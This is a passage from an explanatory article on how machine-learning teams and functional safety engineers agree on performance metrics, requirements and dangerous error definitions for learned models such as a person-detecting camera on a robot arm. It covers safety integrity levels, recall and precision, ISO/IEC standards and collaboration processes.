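# How machine-learning teams and functional safety engineers define AI performance metrics together before deployment

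## What safety engineers and machine-learning teams each measure

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. Engineers long built these systems from relays, and since the 1990s they have increasingly used programmable controllers. Manufacturers are now beginning to give part of the job to machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Before such a model is deployed, functional safety engineers estimate how often the protection will fail when someone depends on it, while machine-learning teams measure how often the model gives the right answer on a set of test examples. The two results are in different units, and a machine can still be dangerous when its model has an excellent test score.

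In one example, an unfenced robot arm moves parts between two benches in a workshop. A neural network processes each image from a camera above the arm and reports whether a person is present. When it reports one, the robot's controller stops the arm before the person can reach it.

### From a hazard to a safety target

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) defines harm to include injury and damage to health, property or the environment. In the workshop, the hazard is the moving arm with someone inside its reach. Safety engineers assess the risk by asking what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences, often in a meeting with the people who design, run and maintain the equipment. Then they compare the result with the risk that is tolerable in that setting.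 According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), defining tolerable risk takes a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public.

When the risk is too high, good practice is for engineers to first try to remove the danger through design, for example by using a slower and lighter arm. They then add guards and protective devices, and finally provide information for users. Functional safety belongs to the second step. The camera and everything connected to it perform a safety function, which is a specific action that keeps the machine safe. In this case, the function is to stop the arm when a person comes near. Each time the function has to act is called a demand.

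A dangerous failure is one that stops the safety function from acting when it is needed, or that itself creates a hazard. If the arm halts for no reason, the factory loses production but nobody gets hurt, so engineers usually class the failure as safe. They also consider whether anyone would notice a failure. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* separates failures that online diagnostics reveal from those that can stay hidden until someone tests the function. When the network misses a person, the failure is hidden, because the controller receives the same signal as it does when the workshop is empty.

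The risk assessment also determines how often the function may fail. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own band of failure probability. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), lists the bands as follows.

| Level | Demands less than once a year: probability of failure per demand | Demands more often, or continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
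|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A safety target is the highest acceptable frequency or probability of a dangerous failure, stated per hour, per flight or per demand. In Lundteigen's example, a function is allowed to fail on one in 200 demands. If a demand arises once a year, the function fails to prevent the hazardous event once in 200 years on average. People walk up to the robot many times a day, so the target for its safety function is a rate per hour. At SIL 2, that function must fail dangerously less than once per million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous operation.

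Machine builders may instead use ISO 13849-1, which defines performance levels from a to e. Guides such as *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (2017), from IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, can help designers select the required level for each safety function. The sequence from hazard to risk, function, level and target is the same.

### Random failures, systematic failures and software

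Engineers can calculate figures as small as these only for part of the system. Hardware wears out, and when the camera's image sensor fails or a relay contact sticks, engineers call it a random failure. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but records from many identical parts give a usable failure rate.

A systematic failure has a definite cause, recurs whenever the same circumstances recur, and can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists typical circumstances that trigger such failures, including a particular combination of inputs and an environmental condition. For example, entering the wrong stopping distance in a robot's controller is a systematic error because every robot with that program will stop too late whenever a person approaches in the same way. A second controller with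 the same program would also stop the robot too late.

Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* includes a 2005 explanation from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes IEC 61508. The IEC said that specialists did not widely accept that reliability statistics apply to systematic behaviour, so developers could generally show numerically that they had met a target for random hardware failures but not for systematic ones. For software, assessors judge the quality of the development work. "SIL 2 software" is shorthand for software built with techniques adequate for a SIL 2 function.

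The techniques become stricter as the level rises. In the tables that Lundteigen reproduces, systematic checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language has no recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4. The manufacturer ABB allows one graphical programming language on its safety controllers only up to SIL 2, and bans loops in another for all safety applications. This work gives the program a level and a file of evidence, but not a failure probability.

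### From labelled images to a score

A machine-learning team starts by collecting data, which for the robot camera means many thousands of images. A human annotator draws a box around every person in each image. These boxes are the labels, and the team treats them as the truth. The National Academies note that a missing or badly placed box can damage the model's performance.

The team then divides the images into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm uses the training set to adjust the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The team uses the validation set to choose between versions of the network. It doesn't use the test set until the end, because a network can fit the peculiarities of its training images so closely that its score on them overstates how well it will do on new ones. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence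 — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition of TR 5469, lists ways to keep training and test data independent, including process controls, software tools and a separate team or organisation for testing.

The team counts outcomes on the test set. If the question is only whether an image contains a person, four outcomes are possible, and the table of their counts is a confusion matrix. Suppose the test set holds 10,000 images, of which 100 show a person.

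| | Model reports a person | Model reports nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Person present (100 images) | 40 | 60 |
| Nobody present (9,900 images) | 40 | 9,860 |

The 60 images in the top right are false negatives, or misses: the model fails to report something that is there. The 40 in the bottom left are false positives, or false alarms. From the four counts the team can calculate several scores:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (40 + 9,860) / 10,000 = 99%.
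- Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds: 40 / 100 = 40%.
- Precision is the share of reported objects that are real: 40 / 80 = 50%.

When only 1% of images contain a person, a model with 99% accuracy can miss the person in 60 of every 100 images that contain one. A program that answered "nobody" to every image would also be 99% accurate.

Accuracy depends on the mix of images as much as on the model. If the team tested the same network on 5,000 images with a person and 5,000 without, and it erred at the same rates, it would find 2,000 people, miss 3,000 and raise about 20 false alarms. Accuracy would drop to about 70% and precision would climb to 99%, while recall would stay at 40%. Whoever chooses the test images can therefore strongly influence accuracy and precision, and neither score measures how often the network detects a person who walks up to the arm.

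Most detectors output boxes, each with a confidence score, and the team chooses the threshold above which a box counts as a detection. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but usually raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, teams use mean average precision (mAP), which averages precision over recall levels and usually over object classes.

In its simplest form, average precision is the mean of the detector's precision as it finds each person, counting zero for anyone it misses. For example, four people might appear in the test images while the detector outputs five boxes. In order of confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, and the fourth person gets no box. Precision is 1/1 when the detector finds the first person, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The average precision is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4,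 or about 0.69. The team repeats this for each class of object and takes the mean. The result is useful for ranking detectors, but it doesn't measure how many people the camera will miss at the threshold the robot uses.

### Why the test score does not show whether the target is met

The safety engineer has a target for the whole function, in dangerous failures per hour, while the machine-learning team measures recall per image. A camera that takes ten images a second records a person's approach many times, so a single miss may do no harm. If misses were independent, a network with 40% recall would miss ten images in a row about 0.6% of the time. But if all 60 misses in the test set show people crouching, a network with the same recall may miss the next person who crouches beside the arm in every image until the arm hits them.

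Crouching would in that case be a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a functional insufficiency. A functional insufficiency is a limit in the system's specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. Whether it matters depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. If people kneel beside the arm to pick up dropped parts, the ODD has to include kneeling and crouching. An average over whatever images the team collected doesn't show that the system works for those postures. The National Academies observe that machine-learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes in unusual ones. People in unusual postures may be the ones who most need the arm to stop.

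The safety engineer also cannot treat the network as ordinary software and assign it a level of rigour. Lundteigen explains why by comparing learned models with the properties that IEC 61508 expects of safety software. A learned model's specification is implicit in its training data, so a reviewer has no complete text to check the model against. A reviewer also learns little from inspecting the code, because the model's behaviour comes from its learned parameters. Finally, a safety system must behave predictably, but a model with incomplete training data may give unexpected outputs. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, as not permitting artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is slightly milder, stating that the mature functional safety standards do not cover the technology and that some explicitly forbid it.

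Safety engineers judge conventional software by evidence that it was developed rigorously, without assigning it a failure probability. A learned model has a measured error rate, but that rate alone does not show how likely the model is to cause harm. The National Academies conclude that verification of learned components has to rely on testing, since formal proof does not scale to large networks. TR 5469 similarly suggests that engineers use target failure rates and confidence intervals to set the size of a test database for human detection. This departs considerably from the IEC's 2005 position because it assigns a statistical rate to systematic errors. The approach is defensible only if the test images resemble the situations the robot will encounter.

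To connect their measurements, the two teams need a model requirement, which is a testable statement of the metric and threshold the learned model must meet and the conditions in which it must meet them. For example, a requirement could set a minimum recall for people within three metres of the arm, in the postures and lighting that the ODD describes, although someone would still have to justify the number. "At least 99% accuracy" is not a model requirement because it doesn't specify the conditions.

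### The standards and what they leave open

Five documents come up again and again in this work:

- IEC 61508 applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and many sector standards build on it.
- ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Its subject is malfunction, when something in the vehicle's electronics or software goes wrong.
- ISO 21448 (2022) deals with vehicle functions that work as designed and still create risk, because a situation exceeds their capabilities or because people misuse them in foreseeable ways.
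- ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 gives guidance on AI in safety functions for all industries. It places AI technology in three classes according to how far existing standards suffice. The software libraries beneath a neural network can fall in Class I, where they do. The network itself more likely falls in Class II, where a team must add further methods, or Class III, for which no adequate methods were known at publication.
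- ISO/PAS 8800:2024 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI elements in road vehicles. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a document with less standing than a full International Standard.

The last two are already under revision. ISO's PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has had the status "to be revised" since 10 February 2026, and ISO has abandoned two earlier projects to revise it as a multi-part specification. Its planned successor, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, entered the work programme on 7 October 2026 as a full International Standard. Part 1 will cover definitions and concepts, Part 2 will cover general requirements, and later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning. Work on a separate technical report about metrics began in June 2026, according to the project entry *Methods and metrics for evaluating road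 vehicle AI safety* at DIN, the German standards institute.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is due to succeed TR 5469 and, unlike it, will set requirements. DIN's project entry for Part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, describes it as a document for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026, the latest step on record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Teams that start a project in December 2026 therefore still work from the 2024 texts.

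Those texts give guidance on metrics but no figures, which the developer has to supply. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 states that better accuracy suggests better quality but is generally not enough to ensure the required safety properties. It warns that any metric reduces information and can hide safety issues, and it recommends using several metrics together, including counts of safety-related misclassifications. Confidence in a metric should reflect the number of test cases, and the amount of test data should reflect the risk reduction that the hazard analysis requires.

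PAS 8800 has a subclause on metrics, measurements and threshold design, and an informative annex of typical machine-learning metrics. Its introduction explains that AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Each project must instead build its own assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI elements are safe enough. *ISO/PAS 8800*, a page by Validas, which sells tool qualification, compares this with traditional software standards, which recommend specific methods such as code coverage in unit tests. Developers of conventional code can look up what an assessor will expect at a given level, but the two teams working on the robot camera have to derive the required recall themselves and defend it.

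## Who works together, when, and on which documents

The teams rely on each other to work out what recall the robot camera needs. The safety engineer has to know what a network can achieve to judge whether a requirement is realistic, and the machine-learning team has to know which postures, distances and lighting matter before it can choose its images. The teams therefore need an agreed order of work and a few shared documents.

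According to the National Academies, the dominant approach in machine learning assumes that the data already exist, whereas safety engineers usually first specify which data to collect and how good they must be. If the training images show nobody crouching, then detecting crouching people is in effect not one of the network's requirements.

The National Academies found in 2025 that safely building machine learning into physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering. They want machine-learning researchers to consider the whole system and safety engineers to account for the peculiarities of learned models. For now, most projects have to combine this expertise by bringing people from both fields into the same meetings.

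### Four deadlines

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, build an assurance argument and define the AI safety requirements before they start data management and model development. They derive those requirements from several sources, including the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and safety analyses.

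*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, likewise builds safety assurance into model development. A team that completes its six stages has 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. A journal version of AMLAS, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, followed in 2025.

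The work on a project such as the robot camera has four deadlines, although neither method divides it in exactly the following way.

| Deadline | What the teams settle | Who supplies it | Where they record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before data collection | Hazards, safety target, ODD, dangerous errors, first model requirements | Safety engineers, with workshop staff, system engineers and the machine-learning team | Safety requirements, ODD description, data specification |
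| Before training | Labelling rules, division of the data, choice of metrics | Machine-learning team, with safety engineers checking | Labelling guide, data set record, metrics log |
| Before the final test | Thresholds, test conditions, amount of evidence, rule for passing | Both teams, with whoever runs the test | Test plan |
| Before release | Results, remaining weaknesses, limits on use | Testers report the results and safety engineers judge them | Test report, assurance argument |

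The first deadline involves the most people. The safety engineer identifies the hazard, the safety function and its target. Workshop staff know that people kneel to pick up dropped parts, or that the evening shift turns off half the lights. The system engineer knows how long the arm takes to stop and what the camera can see from its mounting. The machine-learning team judges what a network could achieve, training one on a small pilot set first if necessary. Hazard-analysis methods structure these discussions, but *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) notes that developers of machine-learning products rarely adopt such methods because they take a lot of time and depend on experienced specialists.

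Safety engineers also have to turn the target for the whole machine into one the model can meet. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that PAS 8800 assumes someone has already done this by breaking the vehicle's acceptable risk down into error rates and similar figures for the AI component. That breakdown is not available for cars that drive themselves but may prompt the driver to take over. A project that starts with PAS 8800 may therefore lack its first input.

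Before training, the teams agree on what the labels mean. Annotators need to know whether a hand at the edge of the image or someone behind a glass door counts as a person. A safety engineer should answer these questions, because a hand may be the first part of a worker to reach the robot arm. The teams also decide which images to set aside for the final test and who may look at them.

By the third deadline, both teams should have signed a test plan that fixes the detector's confidence threshold, the network version and the pass mark. Anyone who sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that the model already meets. Before release, the safety engineer compares the test report with the requirements and completes the assurance argument, including any restrictions on how the factory may use the robot.

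These documents are useful only if people outside the team that wrote them can understand them. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends separate documentation for the system, its subsystems and its components, including the data. The owner of each part should approve its documents, someone should track every change, and everyone should use the same terms. For the robot, the teams need to agree early on whether "failure" means that the model misses a person in one image or that the arm doesn't stop.

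Information also has to flow back up. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) combines ISO 26262 with PAS 8800 in a case study of a learned model that estimates a battery's state of charge. The developers allocate safety requirements down to the AI system, but because these are hard to meet, the safety concept of the surrounding system needs repeated feedback. If a pilot network can't detect people behind the bench, the system engineer may need to add a second camera, and it is better to find that out before recording the main data set.

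### What becomes expensive to change

Suppose the machine-learning team spends six weeks recording 50,000 images, 5,000 of which show a person, and the annotators record only bounding boxes. A safety engineer then joins the project and asks for recall within three metres of the arm, with separate figures for standing and crouching people.

Posture is visible in the images. If an annotator needs 30 seconds to add it to each image with a person, the job takes about 42 hours. Distance is harder to add because the team may not be able to reconstruct it from a box unless someone measured the camera's position and angle. If nobody crouched during those six weeks, relabelling will not help, and the team has to record new images, train the network again and repeat the tests. The biggest setback would be finding that the bench blocks the camera's view of the floor, because the camera then has to move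 and the existing images no longer match its view.

Late input can also spoil the test set. Data leakage occurs when the same or very similar data appear in both the training set and the test set, which makes the test score too high. A camera that records ten images a second produces many near-copies, and a random split will put some of them in each set. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes remedies for car data, such as dividing it by route, or by place and time. These remedies depend on good metadata, meaning records of when, where and how each image was produced. If the robot team didn't note the date and recording session, it will struggle to separate the images later.

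A safety engineer with limited time should first review the camera position, the situations to record, the labels and the metadata, because other decisions can wait. The team can change the detector's confidence threshold after training, and it can calculate a new metric from stored outputs in minutes if the labels contain the necessary facts.

### What interviews show about the collaboration

Safety specialists and developers misunderstood each other long before their products used machine learning. For *Communication channels in safety analysis*, Wang, Graziotin and colleagues (2018) surveyed 39 experts and interviewed 21 at companies that build safety-critical systems. The participants included functional safety managers. People communicated mostly to clarify safety requirements, fix immediate problems and share safety knowledge. The ten main challenges included fragmented and inconsistent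 information, misunderstandings between developers and safety analysts, and the confidentiality of the analyses. Confidentiality could be a serious problem for a machine-learning team, because the team can't collect images of a dangerous situation if nobody is allowed to tell them about it.

Early research on machine-learning teams looked at how they worked with software and business colleagues. *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) is a case study at IBM based on ten interview sessions with four people from one department. It draws on shared mental models, which are team members' common understanding of the task and of who is responsible for what. One interviewee spent two to three days preparing three slides to explain precision and recall. The audience understood the terms better afterward but still couldn't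 relate them to the effect on the business. Colleagues used to fixed rules also expected a particular data point to always produce a match.

A safety engineer who learns the definition of recall could have the same difficulty relating it to the safety target. However, the IBM interviews are weak evidence about other workplaces, and they cover only the AI developers' side.

The largest of these early studies, *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), drew on interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. Of these practitioners, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and nine mainly on software engineering. Thirteen organisations built the model first and then a product around it, 13 built the model for an existing or planned product, and two developed both in parallel. Even when the product came first, teams often didn't turn its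 requirements into clear requirements for the model. Model teams seldom received any requirements beyond accuracy and data security and privacy.

Several interviewees described promises or decisions that others had made without them. A project manager wanted to claim that a model had no false positives, and one product team chose the type of data without asking the people who would train models on it. Disagreements about training data were the most common problem. One model team received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows, and labelling companies working from the same unclear specification produced widely different labels. Several annotators would need to test a labelling guide for the robot camera before the main labelling begins.

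Nahar and colleagues recommend involving data scientists when a team first draws up product requirements. The two organisations that worked in parallel reported fewer problems, but two cases are too few to show that the order of work was the reason. The sample included few managers, no dedicated data experts and no clients. The participant list includes no safety engineers, so the study offers only indirect evidence about functional safety.

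Research on cars has come closer. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports interviews with 19 people from five companies, which revealed problems with requirements that heavily affect functional safety assurance. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) draws on group interviews and a workshop in Sweden, for which the researchers sought people with experience in fields including safety engineering. Part of the interviews covered how a learned model can fit into the safety case. The interviewees for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn and colleagues, 2023) included a functional safety manager.

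Three interview studies from 2026 also deal largely or entirely with safety-critical perception, but none lists a safety engineer among its participants' job titles. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) covers 16 practitioners from nine organisations. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) draws on 16 interviews about requirements that change faster than their documentation. Babu and colleagues interviewed ten people at one carmaker: two in design, six who prepared data or built and tested models, and two in verification.

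Those ten defined data leakage similarly but had different concerns. Machine-learning engineers saw it as a problem of how the data are divided or validated, while design and verification engineers thought about whether the data represented the intended situations. Both checks are necessary, because a test set can be completely separate from the training set and still contain no crouching people. Two colleagues who agree that "the test data are clean" may therefore have checked different things.

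### Negotiating requirements with MLTE

Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE) is a process and software package that makes such conversations a set part of the project. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design with two negotiations, in which model developers and the future users or owners of the system agreed first on accuracy goals and later on wider requirements such as robustness and use of computing resources. In the current version, 2.6.0, negotiation continues throughout development. The participants exchange information about the requirements, the available data and the environment in which the model will run, and record their agreements on a Negotiation Card.

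The participants turn vague wishes into scenarios with six parts, a technique from software architecture that Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, adapted to learned models. A scenario for the robot might look like this:

| Part | Robot camera |
|---|---|
| Stimulus | A person crouches within three metres of the arm |
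| Source of the stimulus | A worker who has dropped a part |
| Environment | Normal operation under evening lighting |
| Artifact | The person-detection network |
| Response | The network reports a person |
| Response measure | Recall at or above the agreed value |

Each part except the artifact helps define the test. The stimulus and its source determine which images the team needs, and the environment determines the conditions the test must reproduce. The response becomes the measurement, and the response measure becomes the condition for passing. In an example by Brower-Sinning and colleagues, an app that identifies flowers must reach 90% accuracy in every section of a botanical garden, so high accuracy in one section can't make up for low accuracy in another.

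Testing has two phases. In the first, the developers check whether the trained model beats an agreed baseline. If it doesn't, they go back to the Negotiation Card and train again. In the second, after negotiating again or updating the card, they test the model against all the requirements from the surrounding system. If the stakeholders are dissatisfied with the final report, they discuss whether the requirements are realistic or whether the team should experiment further. In a safety function, they can't simply relax a requirement that the model has missed, because the safety target stays the same. Another part of the system has to compensate, for example by moving the arm more slowly.

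MLTE's description refers to stakeholders in general, so a project has to invite its functional safety engineers deliberately. The project should also hold the first negotiation before anyone collects data. Otherwise, the discussion of the "available data" may start with images that the team can no longer change.

The evidence for MLTE is favourable but limited. In 2023 it had not yet been evaluated empirically. By 2024 several teams in one organisation had adopted it, after many of their models had failed during integration, testing or operation. The teams reported that MLTE made developers look beyond model performance and helped them find failures before deployment. Brower-Sinning and colleagues give no failure counts and do not compare these teams with teams that worked without MLTE.

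### The shared log in autotech.agil

In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent process that gives safety engineers their own role. They developed it in autotech.agil, a German project with around 40 institutions from industry, science and the public sector. The project worked on four prototype vehicles meant to drive in cities without a driver's supervision. Such vehicles have to monitor their own performance, so the partners needed to agree on performance indicators, the quantities the vehicles would measure while driving.

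The process has four roles:

- Safety engineers select the relevant scenarios and define the safety requirements.
- Function experts know how an individual function works, what its limits are and how it can fail. The people who build a learned perception model belong here.
- Architectural system engineers know which parts of the vehicle connect to which, and add the interfaces through which it will exchange the indicators.
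- Self-perception coordinators run the discussions and document the results.

The work starts from a description of the vehicle's uses and a preliminary architecture, and follows two paths. On the top-down path, safety engineers begin with a requirement. They ask for the probability that the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian on a crossing, because it may then hit that person. The vehicle can't measure this probability directly while driving, since it has no record of the pedestrians it fails to detect. The function experts therefore propose substitutes, such as the model's estimated uncertainty, the time of day, the weather and the vehicle's speed.

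On the bottom-up path, function experts start from what can go wrong with their own component. Direct sunlight can overexpose a camera, dirt or a plastic bag can cover the lens, and a processor can overheat. The experts might suggest a temperature reading and a simple signal that shows whether the perception function is fully impaired. A safety engineer who started only from collisions could overlook some of these causes.

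Both groups enter their proposals in a shared performance indicator log. Each entry needs at least a description, a range of technically possible values and a unit. The project also found it useful to add the indicator's uncertainty. The coordinators ask for missing details and merge entries that describe the same thing. The architectural engineers and function experts then work out whether the vehicle can provide each indicator, given constraints such as data formats, timing and bandwidth. If it can't, the participants have to find a solution or lose that information.

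Before the process existed, people were often unsure what information the others needed and who was responsible for specifying it. Safety engineers usually understood why the indicators mattered, but function experts often felt supplying the information was an extra burden. Explaining who needed it and why helped motivate them. In workshops, safety engineers found the top-down path easier to follow and function experts found the bottom-up path easier, which is a good reason to keep both.

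The partners had also underestimated how hard it would be for newcomers to understand vehicles inherited from an earlier project. A browser-based tool for documenting the architecture helped, and it was easier to learn than conventional modelling software. However, it lacked formal links between requirements, interfaces and other documents, so nobody could reliably trace every decision back to its origin.

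This is an experience report by participants, with no comparison group. It covers indicators used during operation, and Schubert and colleagues leave thresholds out of its scope. To adapt the log for tests before deployment, a team would have to add the threshold, the conditions in which it applies, the safety requirement behind it and the test set. For the robot camera, an entry could then specify recall (0 to 100%), with its statistical uncertainty, for crouching people within three metres.

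### Whether early involvement helps

No published study appears to compare machine-learning projects that involved safety engineers early with similar projects that brought them in late. The case for starting early is based on experience, interviews and reasoning about how these systems are developed.

In a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, the U.S. Department of Defense (2025) calls it essential to involve test teams early, because developers continually refine a model and have to keep evaluating it. *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with two software engineers and two data scientists who had built a system for settling legal disputes in Rio de Janeiro. The four believed that better collaboration could have kept errors from being found so late. But people who look back on a problem may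 overestimate how easily they could have avoided it, and this project involved no safety function.

*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) reviews figures on the cost of correcting software problems late. In a well-known summary, Boehm and Basili stated that fixing a problem after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design, though the factor is closer to five for small, non-critical systems. A later analysis of 171 projects was less clear-cut, so the increase seems to depend on the process and the kind of system. According to the review, it is reasonable to expect the largest increases when an error has become embedded in the architecture, contracts or deployed data, but this is a judgement and not a measured result.

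## Agreeing on which model errors are dangerous

The two teams have to agree on which misses to count before they can set a recall figure for the robot camera. A miss in a single image may do no harm, so they need to define when a run of misses becomes a dangerous failure.

### From harm to an error that a test can count

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) points out that "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to be a requirement. Developers have to specify who counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the system must detect one, and how many wrong results in a row it can tolerate before the machine does something unsafe. In Burton's causal model, a triggering condition leads to a wrong output, which results in an unsafe action only if the software that processes the output doesn't compensate.

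The teams can follow the same chain in the opposite direction, starting from the harm.

| Step | Question | Answer for the robot camera | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Who could get hurt, and how? | The arm strikes a worker | Safety engineer, workshop staff |
| Hazard | In what condition can this happen? | The arm is moving with someone inside its reach | Safety engineer |
| Unsafe action | What does the machine do wrong? | The controller stops the arm too late or not at all, or restarts it too soon | Safety engineer, system engineer |
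| Model output | Which output leads to this action? | "Nobody present" for images of a person within three metres | Machine-learning team |
| Duration | How long must the error last? | Eight images in a row as a person approaches, or 20 in a row beside a stopped arm | System engineer, machine-learning team |
| Metric | What should the test count? | The share of approaches, and of stays beside the stopped arm, that contain such a run of misses | Both teams |

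The durations depend on the machine and the workplace. Suppose a worker walks at two metres a second, covering the last three metres in 1.5 seconds. If the controller and brakes need 0.7 seconds to halt the arm, the network has 0.8 seconds to detect the worker, or eight images at ten images a second. One detection in those eight images is enough. Suppose also that the controller restarts the arm after the network has detected nobody for two seconds. A worker kneeling beside the stopped arm is then in danger if the network misses them in 20 images in a row.

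A design change can alter which errors count as dangerous. To keep the arm from stopping for shadows, the system engineer might make the controller wait for three detections in a row. If the network then missed a person in the third and sixth of the eight images, the arm would not stop and could hit them, even though the network had detected them in the other six. If the engineer instead requires a worker to press a button before the arm restarts, the 20-image error no longer restarts the arm by itself.

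*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots about No Entry signs at airports. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the network has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot needs three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers about 46 metres. The brakes decelerate it at up to six metres per second squared, so stopping takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the system to detect the sign, and it bases its decision on 12 images.

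The robot teams agree that the safety function fails dangerously if the arm is moving when any part of a person comes within its reach, in any condition that the ODD describes. The network causes such a failure if it misses an approaching person in eight consecutive images, or a person beside the stopped arm in 20. To test this, the machine-learning team needs recorded sequences of people approaching, kneeling and leaving, because unrelated photographs, however many, can't reveal consecutive misses.

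### Why false alarms can be dangerous too

An error that is harmless in one function can injure someone in another. If an emergency braking system doesn't detect a pedestrian in time, the car may hit them. If it reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the car may brake hard on a motorway and the driver behind may run into it. A car might also correctly recognise a 30 km/h sign on a slip road but place it beside the main carriageway, and then slow abruptly in fast traffic. A test that only checks whether the network found the sign would miss this error.

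The rule that false negatives are dangerous and false positives are safe holds only for machines that can stop at any moment without endangering anyone. This is usually true of a robot arm but not of a car in the fast lane. Stopping can be dangerous even for the arm. If it halts 20 times a shift because of a coat on a hook, somebody may eventually cover or bypass the camera, and if it halts while pressing a worker against the bench, the worker stays trapped.

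A false negative isn't always dangerous. For example, the network may miss someone who is standing safely behind a fence. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes that counting classification errors isn't enough and that developers have to weight them by importance, which may be difficult with large and complex data.

Specialists can also put an error in the wrong category. Pai reviewed an earlier safety analysis of the airport-sign system and found that its hazard assessment listed an unnecessary alert as a malfunction but treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function, as if the equipment had stopped working. But the network can overlook a sign, and so give no alert, while all the equipment is running. Pai's corrected version puts unnecessary and missing alerts under the same failure condition, so both count towards that condition's probability limit.

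Recent robotaxi recalls involved hazards other than missed pedestrians. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, which had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A test that ends when the machine stops would miss a car that moves off while an officer is still signalling, just as it would miss the robot arm that restarts beside a kneeling worker.

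### What FMEA, HAZOP and STPA ask about a learned model

Safety engineers have several methods for finding such errors before they cause an accident. One of them, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Analysts list what each part or step has to do, how it could go wrong, and the causes and effects of each failure, as Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) explain in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*. The analysts then score each failure for severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. In the usual convention, a detection score of 10 means the failure is very hard to notice.

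For the robot camera, missing crouching people might score 9 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 8 for detection, which multiply to 288. A covered lens might score 9, 3 and 2, which gives only 54, because software easily recognises a black image. The teams can use these products to decide what to work on first, but they aren't probabilities. A rare, easily detected failure that could kill someone (10 × 2 × 2 = 40) ranks below a nuisance that scores 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, so the teams should examine every severe failure, whatever its product.

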